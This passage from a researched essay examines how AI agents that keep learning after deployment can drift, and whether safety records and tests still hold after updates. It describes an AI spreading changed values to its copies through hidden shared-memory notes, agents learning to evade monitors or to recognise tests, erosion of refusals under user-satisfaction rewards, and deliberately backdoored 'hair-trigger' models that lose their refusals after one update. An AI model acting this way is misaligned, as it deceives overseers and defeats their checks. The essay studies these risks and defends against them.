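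Values can also become narrower. Ngo imagines an AI that wants resources in general but trains only where money is available, and ends up wanting only money. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a related process, intrinsification, in which a condition that often accompanies success becomes a goal in itself. A support agent might come to want high ratings even when they no longer reflect good service. On the evidence so far, this is as likely as the grand simplification, and probably easier to detect, because the company could look for odd behaviour around ratings.

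A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and memory can help only if the agent writes its reflections down. Ngo notes that training could also systematise values directly in the weights, where there might be no text to read. Subramani and Arike think strong character training might keep reflection from overriding good motives, but this is a hope about future methods. Bounded updates would limit how much one round of reflection could change the agent, though many small changes could still add up unless the developer compared each version with the original.

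### Values that spread between copies

A changed value is more serious if it can spread to other copies of the agent. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen imagines an AI that occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. On one of these occasions, it writes a striking note in a shared memory that people can't read, so that later copies will care about the issue too.

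Mallen argues that values that lead an agent to seek long-term influence are especially likely to spread this way because, unlike a fondness for short sentences, they give the agent a motive to pass them on. He adds that many of these values are dangerous. The argument holds only if copies share a lasting memory or training updates, at least one copy acquires such a value, and later copies adopt it when they read about it.

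The effect would spread like an infection. Let *R* be the average number of further copies that each affected copy converts before someone removes its notes. In a made-up example where *R* is 1.5, one affected copy leads to about 3,300 new conversions in the twentieth round (1.5²⁰). If *R* is instead 0.8, an outbreak averages five copies in total, because 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. A company could therefore contain an outbreak without catching every bad note, as long as it kept *R* below one. It could do this by dividing the memory between groups of copies or resetting it regularly.

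Han and colleagues' investment game showed that agents influence one another, but imitating a group's choices is a much smaller change than adopting its values. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played characters with assigned values who held repeated conversations. By the strict measure, only 1.9 per cent of GPT-4o's characters and 6.4 per cent of a small Gemma model's characters drifted from their starting values. The mix of values in the group was still distorted, so testing agents one at a time could miss a problem. But if values passed easily between agents in conversation, more characters should have drifted.

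Subramani and Arike also mention chatbot personas that have persuaded users to post prompts online that help others produce the same persona. These cases relied on people to pass the prompts on. Mallen calls the threat "currently speculative" and says there are no clear examples of it.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of Mallen's post expects selection among text memories to be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning. The commenter thinks deployment is very unlikely to produce power-seeking values if training hasn't. That is a good reason to put the risk below that of ordinary reward hacking. The commenter concedes that the argument is weaker if a developer works hard against scheming during training and then ignores it after release.

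Readable memory makes the spread easier to notice, although Mallen warns that agents might hide messages in ordinary text and that developers may find text less useful than other formats. He also suggests using a copy of the AI that can't access the shared memory to monitor the others. The agent started out without the bad value, and a developer can nearly always restore that original version and ask it to examine the memory. Character training would help if it made copies reluctant to adopt what they read, but a copy that agreed with the note might choose not to report it.

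### Improvement or corruption

Mallen concedes that the AI in his example may have a point. Not every value change is a fault, and people would have little reason to want an agent that could never become kinder or fairer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) acknowledges that it can't answer how to tell healthy development from drift or manipulation.

One possible standard is the developer's own statement of what the agent should value. Anthropic, for example, calls *Claude's Constitution* the "final authority" on its vision for Claude's character. Measuring a change against such a document is fairly straightforward, but if the document is wrong, an improvement will look like a fault. Anthropic partly allows for this. In a passage that Subramani and Arike quote, it says it wants to know if Claude comes to disagree after genuine reflection. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's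 Ethical Framework*, it also gives safety priority over Claude's other ethical values because it worries that its attempt to give Claude good values will fail.

Another standard is how the change came about. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that human values naturally change and that only some of these changes are legitimate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how chatbots affect their users' values, offers workable criteria. It counts a change as moral learning if the user thinks the new view through and feels that it represents her own values, and as appropriate correction if she had the facts wrong.

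Suppose a customer asks for a refund one day after the deadline because he was at a funeral, and the support agent grants it. That could be compassion or a habit of chasing ratings. The company could compare similar requests from customers who can rate the agent and customers who can't. If the agent is equally generous to both groups, it may have learned something about hardship that the refund policy fails to account for. If it is generous only to customers who can rate it, the change looks like corruption, even if the agent explains it well.

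The agent's own approval can't settle the matter, because a corrupted agent may sincerely endorse its new values. An earlier snapshot could report a change but would be a poor judge of whether it was an improvement, because it would judge by the old values. Satisfied customers aren't neutral either when someone else pays for their refunds. The company can decide how generous its refunds should be, since that is a local norm and the money is its own. It has a much weaker claim to decide alone that the agent may deceive people, because those people would bear the harm. The agent should be free to argue for such a change, but people who answer to those it could hurt should make the decision.

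## Whether a record earned before an update still counts after it

An update changes the system that a company's record describes, whether it improves the agent's values or corrupts them. Suppose the coding agent finished its 3,000 clean tasks by Friday, and on Monday the same product runs on slightly different weights. The company could keep the whole record, discard it, or count part of it. If the company keeps it all, it assumes that the update did no harm. If it discards the record after each update, a frequently updated agent such as Composer would have almost no record.

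### How test results expire

Formal safety tests have the same problem. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described a government institute that receives a model, tests it and reports on its risks. The report is useful because people go on to use the model the institute tested. If the model keeps learning after release, the report gradually stops describing the model people use. The Initiative says such an evaluation has a half-life, since every interaction may change the model a little.

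Its example is an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, which refuses to write malware when evaluators test it and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers have legitimate discussions with it about vulnerabilities, and it becomes better at exploiting vulnerabilities as a result. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most of them turn out to be honest professionals, so it learns to give way. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and answer them more cautiously.

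Nobody has attacked CodeBot in this story. The change in its refusals is the most plausible part, because a reward based on user satisfaction would rarely penalize CodeBot for giving in. Honest and dishonest users are both pleased to get what they asked for.

These are scenarios, and the Initiative thinks continual learning at scale is still some way off for the most advanced models. The nearest real case is probably Composer's habit of asking needless questions, which grew even though Cursor tested every checkpoint before release.

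A company can respond by testing more often, but an agent that learns from everything it does will also learn from its tests, and may get better at passing them without getting any safer. The company can avoid this by testing a copy and discarding whatever the copy learns. It would still have trouble explaining an accident. If CodeBot wrote malware for someone in month six, investigators would have to work out whether the cause was its original training, something it learned later, or both.

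### Losing the last move

Developers of frozen models do most of their safety work near the end of training, so it can correct what earlier training did and no later training can undo the correction. An agent that learns during deployment keeps changing after this safety work, so what it learns could undo the correction.

*What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote at a 2025 conference on lifelong learning, argues that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static model. Samuel Knoche's post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes one way that assumption could fail. Safety training teaches a model how to respond to things based on how it currently classifies them. If later learning changes what the model counts as deception or harm, the same training may produce different behaviour. After a year of maintenance work, the coding agent might still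 refuse to destroy customer data but regard deleting an old table as routine cleanup.

Other precautions also depend on the developer making the last change to the model. A developer may remove material about biological weapons from a model's pretraining data. A frozen model can look some of it up later, but can use only as much as fits in its input. A learning agent could absorb the material over several months, and a malicious user could supply it in pieces that each look harmless.

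Monitoring also gets harder when an agent learns during deployment. Suppose the company uses a frozen model to check the agent's actions. If the agent sees which actions the monitor blocks and learns from this, it is in effect practising how to get past the monitor. Even without such practice, an update may lead the agent to make new kinds of mistakes that engineers never tuned the monitor to catch.

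An agent's memory is also hard to imitate in a test. Testers can write notes as long as a real agent's, but they would struggle to invent months of events that led to one another and that colleagues remember.

How much of the advantage disappears depends on whether anyone tests the agent between a change and its use. Composer is still tested after each change, but a test that has to fit into a five-hour cycle can't include a month of trial work. An agent with frozen weights may write a note during a task and act on it minutes later with no test in between. Even tests run after a change can miss problems, as OpenAI's did when they failed to catch the sycophancy of the April 2025 version of GPT-4o.

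### Two networks that give the same answers

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test of a model's answers, however thorough, can identify which models can safely take a small update. Two networks can give identical answers to every possible question and then behave very differently after the same harmless update.

A network with only two weights is enough to show how. It multiplies its input by both of them:

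*f*(*x*) = *w*₂ × *w*₁ × *x*.

One version has weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) of (1, 1) and another has (10, 0.1). The weights multiply to 1 in both versions, so each network returns its input unchanged, and nobody could tell them apart by comparing their outputs.

Each network now trains on one example, with input 1 and target 1.1. Both output 1, so both are 0.1 too low. The loss is half the squared error, ½(*f* − 1.1)², and its slope with respect to *w*₁ is (*f* − 1.1) × *w*₂, or −0.1 × *w*₂. With a step size of 0.1, training raises *w*₁ by 0.01 × *w*₂ and, by the same calculation, *w*₂ by 0.01 × *w*₁.

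| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before the update | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Output for *x* = 1 before | 1 | 1 |
| Increase in *w*₁ | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Increase in *w*₂ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Weights after the update | (1.01, 1.01) | (10.001, 0.2) |
| Output for *x* = 1 after | about 1.02 | about 2.00 |

The update moved the first network's answer slightly towards the target and the second's far past it. A network's answer depends only on the product of its weights, but the effect of the update depends on the sum of their squares, which is 2 for the first network and about 100 for the second.

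This toy example overshoots on the very thing it was learning, and a step a tenth as large would have taken the second network almost exactly to 1.1. The theorem covers a more worrying case, where an update on one subject changes the answer to an unrelated question. Bakman and colleagues take the last layer of a network, write it as two matrices, *W*₂*W*₁, and insert a third matrix *A* along with its inverse:

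*W*₂*A*⁻¹*AW*₁ = *W*₂*W*₁.

The inserted matrices cancel, so every answer stays the same, but *A* affects how the weights respond to training. Given the update data and the step size, a designer can choose *A* so that one update makes the network give a particular forbidden answer to a particular question, even if the data is entirely harmless. The proof needs some mild conditions, for instance that the network makes some error on the update data, since otherwise there would be nothing to correct. A larger network can hold more of these hidden answers, perhaps in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

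So no series of questions put to the model before the update, however long, can guarantee how it will behave afterwards. But the theorem doesn't apply to examiners who look at the weights, and anyone who saw 10 and 0.1 side by side in the toy network might well be suspicious. A developer can also update a copy and test the result. And the theorem proves only that such networks exist, not how often ordinary training would produce one.

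### A model built to fail after one update

Bakman and colleagues then built fragile versions of real language models, including Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. During training, they rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests with its current weights. They also computed the weights it would have after one update on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples, and rewarded it if it would comply with the harmful requests using those weights.

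They tested the result on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions that the model had not seen in training. A separate safety model scored the answers, with 1 meaning that all of them were safe. The table compares the fragile model with the ordinary one before and after a single update on different kinds of data.

| Data used for the update | Ordinary model | Fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the update) | 0.975 | 0.954 |
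| The 32 examples used to build the fragile model | 0.973 | 0.085 |
| Other examples from the same dataset | 0.973 | 0.094 |
| A different instruction-following dataset | 0.987 | 0.223 |
| Maths problems | 0.975 | 0.923 |

Before the update, the fragile model looked nearly as safe as the ordinary one. Afterwards, it gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of the harmful instructions. The same method also produced a model that began giving false answers after one update, which reduced its accuracy on trivia questions from 0.549 to 0.062. Another model produced this way began revealing facts it was supposed to have forgotten.

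The trigger was fairly specific. An update on maths problems barely set it off. When the researchers used a step a tenth as large, they failed to build a working trigger, and the resulting models were either unsafe from the start or didn't change.

Bakman and colleagues built these models on purpose and do not claim that normal training commonly produces anything like them. They think milder versions may occur naturally, such as a model that deteriorates after many harmless updates, but they leave the question open. The experiment is a reason not to treat a good test result as a guarantee about the next version, but it is a poor basis for estimating how likely that version is to be bad.

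The ordinary models are more informative about that, and their results are mostly reassuring, since no single update made ordinary Llama noticeably less safe. The study's other model, Mistral-7B, did slightly worse. Its ordinary version's AdvBench score fell from 0.852 to 0.786 after one step on maths problems, which is about 33 more unsafe answers out of 500. Bakman and colleagues count this as stable, and it is stable compared with the fragile models. But one step on a few dozen examples is a tiny update compared with Cursor's, which draw on billions of tokens, so we can't infer much from either result about a month of live training.

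Deliberate sabotage seems the most realistic way for a true hair trigger to reach a company. The company might download an open model from a supplier it doesn't know, test it thoroughly, and then train it on its own code. A dishonest supplier could have prepared the model to lose its refusals during that training. Unlike the networks in the theorem, the fragile language models don't match ordinary ones on every input, so a wide enough set of questions might expose them. Bakman and colleagues reply that the builder could train the model to pass any known set of questions, which is a good reason for testers to keep some secret.

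### How much of the record to keep

Engineers who assess safety-critical systems have long faced a milder version of this problem. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, point out that standard statistical methods require the failure rate to be the same in future use as it was in the record. Any change to the system or its surroundings is therefore supposed to invalidate the record. This is a serious problem for self-driving cars, because collecting enough data on fatal crashes can take years, and *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* notes that every software update can make the old data less predictive.

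Small doubts about each update can add up quickly. Suppose, as an illustration, that each update has a 99 per cent chance of leaving an agent's conduct unchanged, and that the updates are independent. After *k* updates, the old record still applies with probability 0.99ᵏ. At Composer's fastest pace, 144 updates in 30 days, that probability is about 0.23 by the end of the 30 days. It falls to one half after 69 updates, or roughly two weeks at that pace.

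The 99 per cent figure is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. At 99.9 per cent per update, the probability that the record still applied after a month would be 0.87. At 95 per cent, it would be less than 0.001. To be 95 per cent sure that the record still applied after 144 updates, the company would need each update to have no more than about one chance in 2,800 of changing the agent's conduct. Under the zero-failure rule it used for tasks, the company could establish this only by seeing some 8,400 updates in a row leave the agent's conduct unchanged, which would take nearly five years.

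The model is also crude in treating conduct as either unchanged or completely different, whereas most updates probably shift it a little, and some shifts are improvements. It also assumes that updates are independent, which is doubtful when they all follow the same reward. If 144 small changes went in random directions, they would typically add up to about 12 times one change (the square root of 144), but if they all went in the same direction, they would add up to 144 times one change. Composer's reward favoured asking questions at every update, so its changes were more like the second case. A company could therefore see nothing alarming in any single update and still end up with a very different agent.

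Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues provide a more rigorous way to keep part of a record. Let *φ* be the assessors' confidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Even if the old version had an unlimited record without a failure, that record alone would support at most confidence *φ* in the new version. To go higher, the company has to test the new version. After *n* clean tasks with it, the cautious estimate of confidence is

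*c* = *φ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*φ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *φ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ],

where *p* is the highest failure rate the company will accept and *ε* is a lower rate that it has some prior reason to expect. With *φ* at 90 per cent, *p* at 0.1 per cent and *ε* at 0.01 per cent, confidence starts at 90 per cent, reaches about 96 per cent after 1,000 clean tasks, and passes 99 per cent after 3,000. The old record gives the new version a head start, but the company still has to do most of the testing again if it wants to be very sure.

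This formula relies on the strong assumption that the assessors would have confidence *φ* in the new version however safe the old one turned out to be. They can often justify this when the change only adds a protection. If the company adds a monitor that can block the agent's dangerous actions and changes nothing else, the new system should fail dangerously only in cases where the old one would have too. The same reasoning doesn't apply to retraining, because it may change the agent's response to anything.

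Without that assumption, a longer record can count against the new version. If the assessors know only that new versions are usually at least as safe as old ones, the exceptions may be cases where the old version was excellent. A very long clean record makes an excellent old version more likely, so beyond some point more clean tasks lower the cautious estimate of confidence in its replacement. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues admit that this result is counter-intuitive, but it follows from the mathematics.

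A later paper on self-driving cars, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, gives an example of how much old evidence might count when the surroundings change but the system doesn't. In it, 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions could replace about 120 from the new ones, which were probably milder. The method doesn't yet cover software updates, and nobody has worked out a comparable figure for a language model after a round of training.

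Discarding an agent's record after an update can be less cautious than keeping it, because this erases failures as well as successes. Suppose the agent deletes a table on its 2,000th task, the developer retrains it to prevent this, and the company starts counting again from zero. The deletion no longer counts against the agent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, when deciding how much further testing the software needs, it is more conservative to keep both the failure and the earlier successes and to assume that the repair made no difference. If every update reset the record, a developer could clear each failure by releasing a new version.

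### Why people keep their records when they change

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares current evaluations to a driving test, and continual learning to a car that modifies itself after passing. Drivers also change after their tests, as they get older and pick up bad habits, yet most of them keep their licences for decades. The junior engineer will change over the next five years too, and her company won't discard her record every time she learns something. It can seem unfair to hold an agent to a stricter standard than people.

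Defenders of the stricter standard can reply that people change slowly, which gives a manager time to notice a change before it does much damage. But the number of tasks completed between changes is a better measure here than the number of days. If the company's agent completed 100,000 tasks a day and changed every five hours, the company would see nearly 21,000 tasks from each version. An engineer who finished ten tasks a day would need about nine years to do as many, and she would probably change a good deal in that time. A busy agent may therefore provide more evidence between changes than a person does.

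The reply works better for failures that take a long time to appear. If a client's lawyers complain three weeks after an email, the company has already used and replaced about 100 newer versions. The complaint is evidence about a version no longer in use, and the current version may or may not have the same fault.

When one engineer becomes careless, her colleagues can notice and correct her work, but a bad update affects every copy of a model at once, including any that was supposed to check the others. This is a strong reason to be stricter about shared updates. It applies less to an agent whose only changes are in its own private notes, because that agent changes alone, as an engineer does.

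The last reply is that managers can foresee how people will change. An engineer who spends a year learning a new programming language may become faster or more opinionated, but hardly anyone would expect her to become willing to help with crimes. Managers can make such judgements because they have a lifetime of experience with other people. Changes in models are less predictable. For example, models trained on insecure code gave violent advice.

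People are not always predictable. Employees with long, spotless records sometimes steal, which is one reason companies audit their accounts no matter who keeps them. Airline pilots have to pass regular checks throughout their careers. So even with people, a record from years ago is only part of the reason to trust them, and recent evidence is much of the rest. The company trusts its engineer on Monday partly because it saw what she did last week, when she was almost certainly much the same person.

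Foresight seems the most important of these differences. If developers could reliably predict that a round of training on billing code would change only the agent's work on billing code, its record on everything else could still count after the update, even if the update was fast and reached every copy. At present, they usually have to run the training and then test the result.

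## Ways to extend trust to an agent that keeps learning

A developer that can't predict what a round of training will do can at least run it where nobody depends on the result. It can also restrict what training may change, store what the agent learns in a form people can read, or have someone other than the agent decide its permissions. Most of these methods can be combined.

### Learning in private

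In the most conservative arrangement, the agent in service stays frozen while its developer trains a copy on records of its work. *Physical AI* (2026), which covers AI for robots, describes the cycle. Engineers find a gap in the agent's abilities, collect relevant experience, and update the model offline. They then test the new version on the new task, on the old tasks and against safety limits, and release it only if it meets criteria they set beforehand. Their records have to include the model's version, the instruction, the action, the outcome and any human intervention, so that they can trace each failure to a version.

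*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same discipline to language-model agents whose weights stay fixed. The system runs the agent on practice tasks, and a second model describes the failures without seeing how the agent works. Scripts then count the most common kinds of failure, and the system writes one new version of the agent's instructions, code and tools. It either replaces the current version with the new one or discards it. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the share the agent fixed rose from 11 to 22 per cent.

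Zhang's system accepts or rejects a new version using the same practice tasks that suggested the changes, so a version can pass by fitting those tasks too closely. Zhang guards against this with separate tasks, used once at the end. A company that releases a new version every month has no such end point, so it would need fresh test tasks for each release.

Private learning is also too slow for corrections like the account manager's. Behdin and colleagues draw performance under periodic retraining as a sawtooth that falls as the world changes and rises sharply at each update.

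### Testing each update and undoing the bad ones

A release test should compare the new version with the one in service, and it has to measure the right thing. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) further trained two driving planners, programs that choose a car's path, on seven groups of recorded traffic scenes, one group after another. They scored the planners with two kinds of test. An open-loop test compares the planned path with the recorded one. A closed-loop test lets the planner drive in simulation for 20 seconds, so its early mistakes affect what it faces later.

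The final version of a planner called PlanTF scored better than the original on the open-loop test in 6 of 12 runs, but worse on the closed-loop test in all 12. A company that used only the open-loop test would have released six versions that drove worse. A standard measure of forgetting didn't show the decline either, because it compares the final model with the model just after it learned each group, and PlanTF had already got worse by then.

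Li and colleagues also compared results on individual scenarios. In one run, the original PlanTF passed 32 of 56 scenarios. After they retrained all its weights, it failed 19 of those 32 and passed 4 that it had failed before. The second planner lost one scenario out of 48 and gained two when training changed only some small added layers and mixed in stored examples from earlier groups. Across the main experiments, no method measurably improved on the original planner in closed-loop driving.

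Li and colleagues trained the original PlanTF themselves and built the stream of new experience from a public dataset, so the study simulated updates to a car in service. Even so, their result is a good reason not to assume that more experience makes an agent better.

Counting scenarios matters because a higher average can hide new failures. Suppose a new version of the coding agent passes 92 of 100 tests and the old one passed 90. The new version may still fail a few tests that the old one passed, and one of those could be the test about deleting customer records. Zhang's system treats these new failures as the most serious evidence against a release.

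*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tried a simple gate for robot skills. The new and current versions each run 30 fresh episodes, and the new one goes live if its average reward is no more than 10 per cent lower. By the paper's own account, this gate was almost certain to reject the versions deliberately damaged for the experiment, because the damage reduced their reward by 16 to 36 per cent.

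Slow decline would be harder to stop. If each update lowers performance by just under 10 per cent and the gate compares it only with the previous version, seven updates could remove more than half the original performance (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The company should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed early version. Thirty episodes are also too few to rule out rare failures, since an agent that fails about 10 per cent of the time could still complete all 30 without a failure.

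A gate can have more outcomes than pass and fail. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a fixed rule that promotes a version of a language-model application, holds it back for more evidence, or rolls it back. The rule combines measures of the answers' content with measures of how the system produced them, such as delays and which component handled a request.

Gates test a new version before users get it, and rollback restores an earlier version if problems appear afterwards. Restoring an old snapshot doesn't undo the agent's actions, such as deleting a table or sending an email. Rollback must also cover the agent's notes, or the restored model will read the same bad lessons again. The hair-trigger result proves that good answers today can't guarantee good answers after the next update, so a pass applies only to the version tested.

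### Limiting how far the weights can move

A guarantee given in advance would avoid some of this testing. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region around the current weights where every setting still meets a chosen standard on the old task. Training may move the weights anywhere inside that region. If an update would take them outside it, the method moves them to the nearest point inside.

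Suppose both weights in the two-weight network *f*(*x*) = *w*₂ × *w*₁ × *x* are 1, and its answer to an input of 1 must stay between 0.75 and 1.25. If each weight may range from 0.9 to 1.1, the smallest possible answer is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the largest is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, so every pair of weights in that region gives an acceptable answer. If training proposes weights of 1.3 and 1.05, the method reduces the first to 1.1, and the network answers 1.155.

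The network with weights 10 and 0.1 gives the same answers before training, but in an equally large region around its weights, their product can be anything from 0 (9.9 × 0) to 2.02 (10.1 × 0.2). The method would have to shrink the region, so it can distinguish these two networks, which is impossible from their answers alone.

For a region *T*, the guarantee is that

E[*φ*(*w*′, *x*)] ≤ *δ* for every *w*′ in *T*,

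where *φ* is a penalty for the answer that weights *w*′ give to input *x*, and *δ* is the highest average penalty the developer will accept. It holds whatever data or training method produced the update. Even a malicious user's feedback couldn't push the average penalty on the old task above *δ*.

Nobody can test every input, so the method tests *N* examples and adds a safety margin. If penalties range from 0 to 1, the margin for 95 per cent confidence is √(ln 20 / (2*N*)), or about 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 examples. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10 per cent at that confidence, the developer must show that no setting in the region gets more than about 6.1 per cent of the examples wrong.

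Rare failures need far more data. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.5 million examples. The zero-failure rule would need only 3,000, but the developer would have to prove that no setting in the region fails on any of them.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for small image classifiers and for a single layer trained on top of frozen language models, for instance to detect hate speech. But the guarantees limited the models' ability to learn new tasks. In one test on handwritten digits, the basic method reached only 20 per cent accuracy on a second task. Freezing the weights that mattered most to the first task raised this to 39 per cent at best. Supplying sample data from the second task in advance raised it to 73 per cent, but such data would be hard to provide for an agent meant to learn things nobody foresaw.

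The calculated bounds also loosen as networks get deeper, so the early layers of a large model might hardly be able to change. And the guarantee covers only average performance on the old task, so it doesn't extend to a production database that the old task never included.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a looser limit, under which a model is evaluated again once it drifts a set distance from its tested state. This requires no proof, but someone has to find a measure of distance that tracks changes in the model's behavior.

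Developers can also limit the damage by choosing what the model learns from. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how much each training example would change the model's weights. Among harmless examples, those that would change the weights most also weakened refusals most. Their method drops examples on which the model's error is unusually high or low, then keeps the 20% of each batch whose effect on the weights is closest to the median.

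They trained three models on general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench's harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four stages.

| Model | Ordinary training | Random examples | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 |

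Selection helped every model, though the results varied widely between stages, especially for Llama. It slowed the loss of safety but did not prevent it, since Qwen2.5 and Llama had started at about 2 and 3 per cent. Selection also took 51 per cent more computing.

A training example changes the model a lot when the model would have answered very differently. In these experiments, such examples were often questions with very short correct answers, which the model would have answered at length. But an important correction at work also requires something the agent would not have done, so the filter might discard the account manager's rule along with the harmful examples. Bach and colleagues didn't test corrections of that kind.

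### Keeping lessons where people can read them

Text notes are easy to inspect, but there may be too many for anyone to read. Agents may edit their files many times a day, and nearly all the edits are harmless.

Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, tried to score edits automatically. They worked with skill files, which tell an agent how to do particular jobs, and with one trait, the tendency to seek sensitive data. An embedding model, which represents text as numbers, turns the file before and after an edit into two lists of 4,096 numbers. Subtracting the first list from the second gives the direction of the change, *d*, which they scale to a length of 1. The score is

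*s* = *d* · *v* + *b*,

where *v* is a direction learned from labelled edits and *b* is a constant. A positive score means that the edit makes the agent more inclined to seek sensitive data.

The researchers made 68 edits to 63 public skill files. They scored each edit with a model fitted to the other 67 and got the direction right for 62, or 91.2 per cent. All six errors had scores close to zero. Keyword rules were right for 63.2 per cent, partly because they can't easily distinguish "collect the passwords" from "never collect the passwords".

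GPT-5.4 got all 68 right when the researchers just asked it. Leshin and colleagues accept that a language model may be the better choice for high-stakes decisions. Their own method is fast and always gives the same score for the same edit, so it suits routine monitoring of many agents. Both results probably overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers had written edits that clearly raised or lowered the trait. Someone trying to evade the score could word an edit more carefully.

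In a live trial on the team's own engineering assistant, the largest score went to an edit that added many functions for logging in to other machines and setting them up, which was sensible to flag. But the coding agent's note "Reviewers approve billing changes once the tests pass" has nothing to do with sensitive data, so a score for this trait would probably miss it. The company would need separate scores for haste, flattery and any other trait it worried about.

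Combining the risks from many files is also difficult. If an agent has 50 skill files and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a violation, the chance that at least one does is about 39 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Leshin and colleagues suggest weighting files by how often the agent uses them. If it uses them all equally, this gives 1 per cent, the risk from a typical file. A company deciding on permissions should care more about the 39 per cent chance that at least one file causes a violation.

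### Testing where the learning leads

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how an agent develops over time, because the company can't predict the effects of six more months of learning by reviewing today's notes. In a sandbox, evaluators give the agent a long series of simulated tasks, with simulated users who react to it, and let it learn as it would in deployment. At intervals they pause the learning, measure the agent's abilities and tendencies, and let it continue. They repeat the whole run many times to estimate how often the agent ends up behaving badly. They can also use the data to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed agent will change.

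The forecasts could fail if small differences grow. Suppose the sandbox copy differs from the deployed agent by one part in a thousand, and the gap doubles with every session. After ten sessions the gap is about a thousand times larger (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and the sandbox copy can no longer be used to predict how the deployed agent will behave.

An agent might also settle into any of several patterns of behaviour, only some of which appear in the sandbox. If 100 runs all end well, up to about 3 per cent of deployments could still end badly, even if the simulated work matches the real work perfectly. A sandbox can also be too short to reveal a problem. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent became unsafe only after round 60, so it would have passed a 50-round sandbox.

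This is a proposal, and Pacchiardi and colleagues say that only experiments can establish how common these obstacles are. They want evaluators to start with today's agents, and developers to build agents whose updates shrink small differences and that have a circuit breaker to pause or reverse learning when something goes wrong.

Current safety tests are also too expensive to repeat continually. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company updating its own model every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Chan calls for cheap, fast tests that models wouldn't simply learn to pass.

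One candidate is metamorphic testing, which checks that a model's behaviour stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. Chan's example is a self-driving car, which should obey traffic laws the same way day and night, even after the laws have changed. Similarly, a company could check whether its coding agent still asks before editing billing code when the request comes from a director instead of an intern. These tests are useful for a learning agent because testers don't need to know the right answer in advance. Chan notes that researchers haven't yet applied them to continual learning, and she thinks they probably won't be enough on their own.

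### Keeping authority outside the agent

The company may not need to forecast everything the agent will learn if learning can't give it more authority. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting a robot's skills grow without limit while a contract fixes its authority. The contract lists what the robot is for, what it may do, which bodies it may use and who may update it. A signed log records what changes as the robot learns within the contract, and only the operator's signature can widen the contract.

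A gate enforces the contract by checking what each action would do. If the coding agent tried to run a script called "tidy" that deleted a table, the gate would assess the deletion and ignore the name. Qin and colleagues tested several gates against 32 disguised attempts to break the rules. A gate that checked only names let 75 per cent through, while one that traced what each action touched let none through. The result depends on the tracer identifying every effect correctly. That is feasible for a restricted set of actions, but no method can do it for every possible program.

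Qin and colleagues argue that good conduct alone can't justify wider authority, because months of good behaviour don't rule out that the agent has gained some power nobody noticed. Behavioural tests have the same weakness. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave identical answers to the researchers' 24 test items, so those tests couldn't have revealed that a supplier had swapped one model for the other.

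An agent can still earn trust under this arrangement, because an operator can read its log and then sign for wider permissions. A junior engineer gets access to the production database in the same way, when her manager grants it because of her record. The agent gives up only automatic promotion, since no record, however long, widens its permissions unless someone decides to.

The objection is stronger for everyday discretion. People let an experienced engineer take on a related task without asking. An agent that needs a signature for every new kind of action can't earn that freedom, and an operator who has to sign constantly will stop reading what they sign, much as Claude Code's users approve nearly every request. Qin and colleagues suggest a lighter signature for routine extensions within limits the operator has already approved. This would restore some discretion if someone sets the limits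 well.

Fixed authority also doesn't stop the agent from misusing the powers it has. If the contract allows it to email clients, it can still email the wrong one. Qin and colleagues disclose that they built the system they use as their main example. They know of no trial that has taken one agent through its whole working life under such a contract.

### What the law asks of systems that change

Medical regulators already approve some changes to devices before they happen. In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Under the FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, the manufacturer should describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the manufacturer follows the authorised plan, it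 doesn't have to make a new submission for each change.

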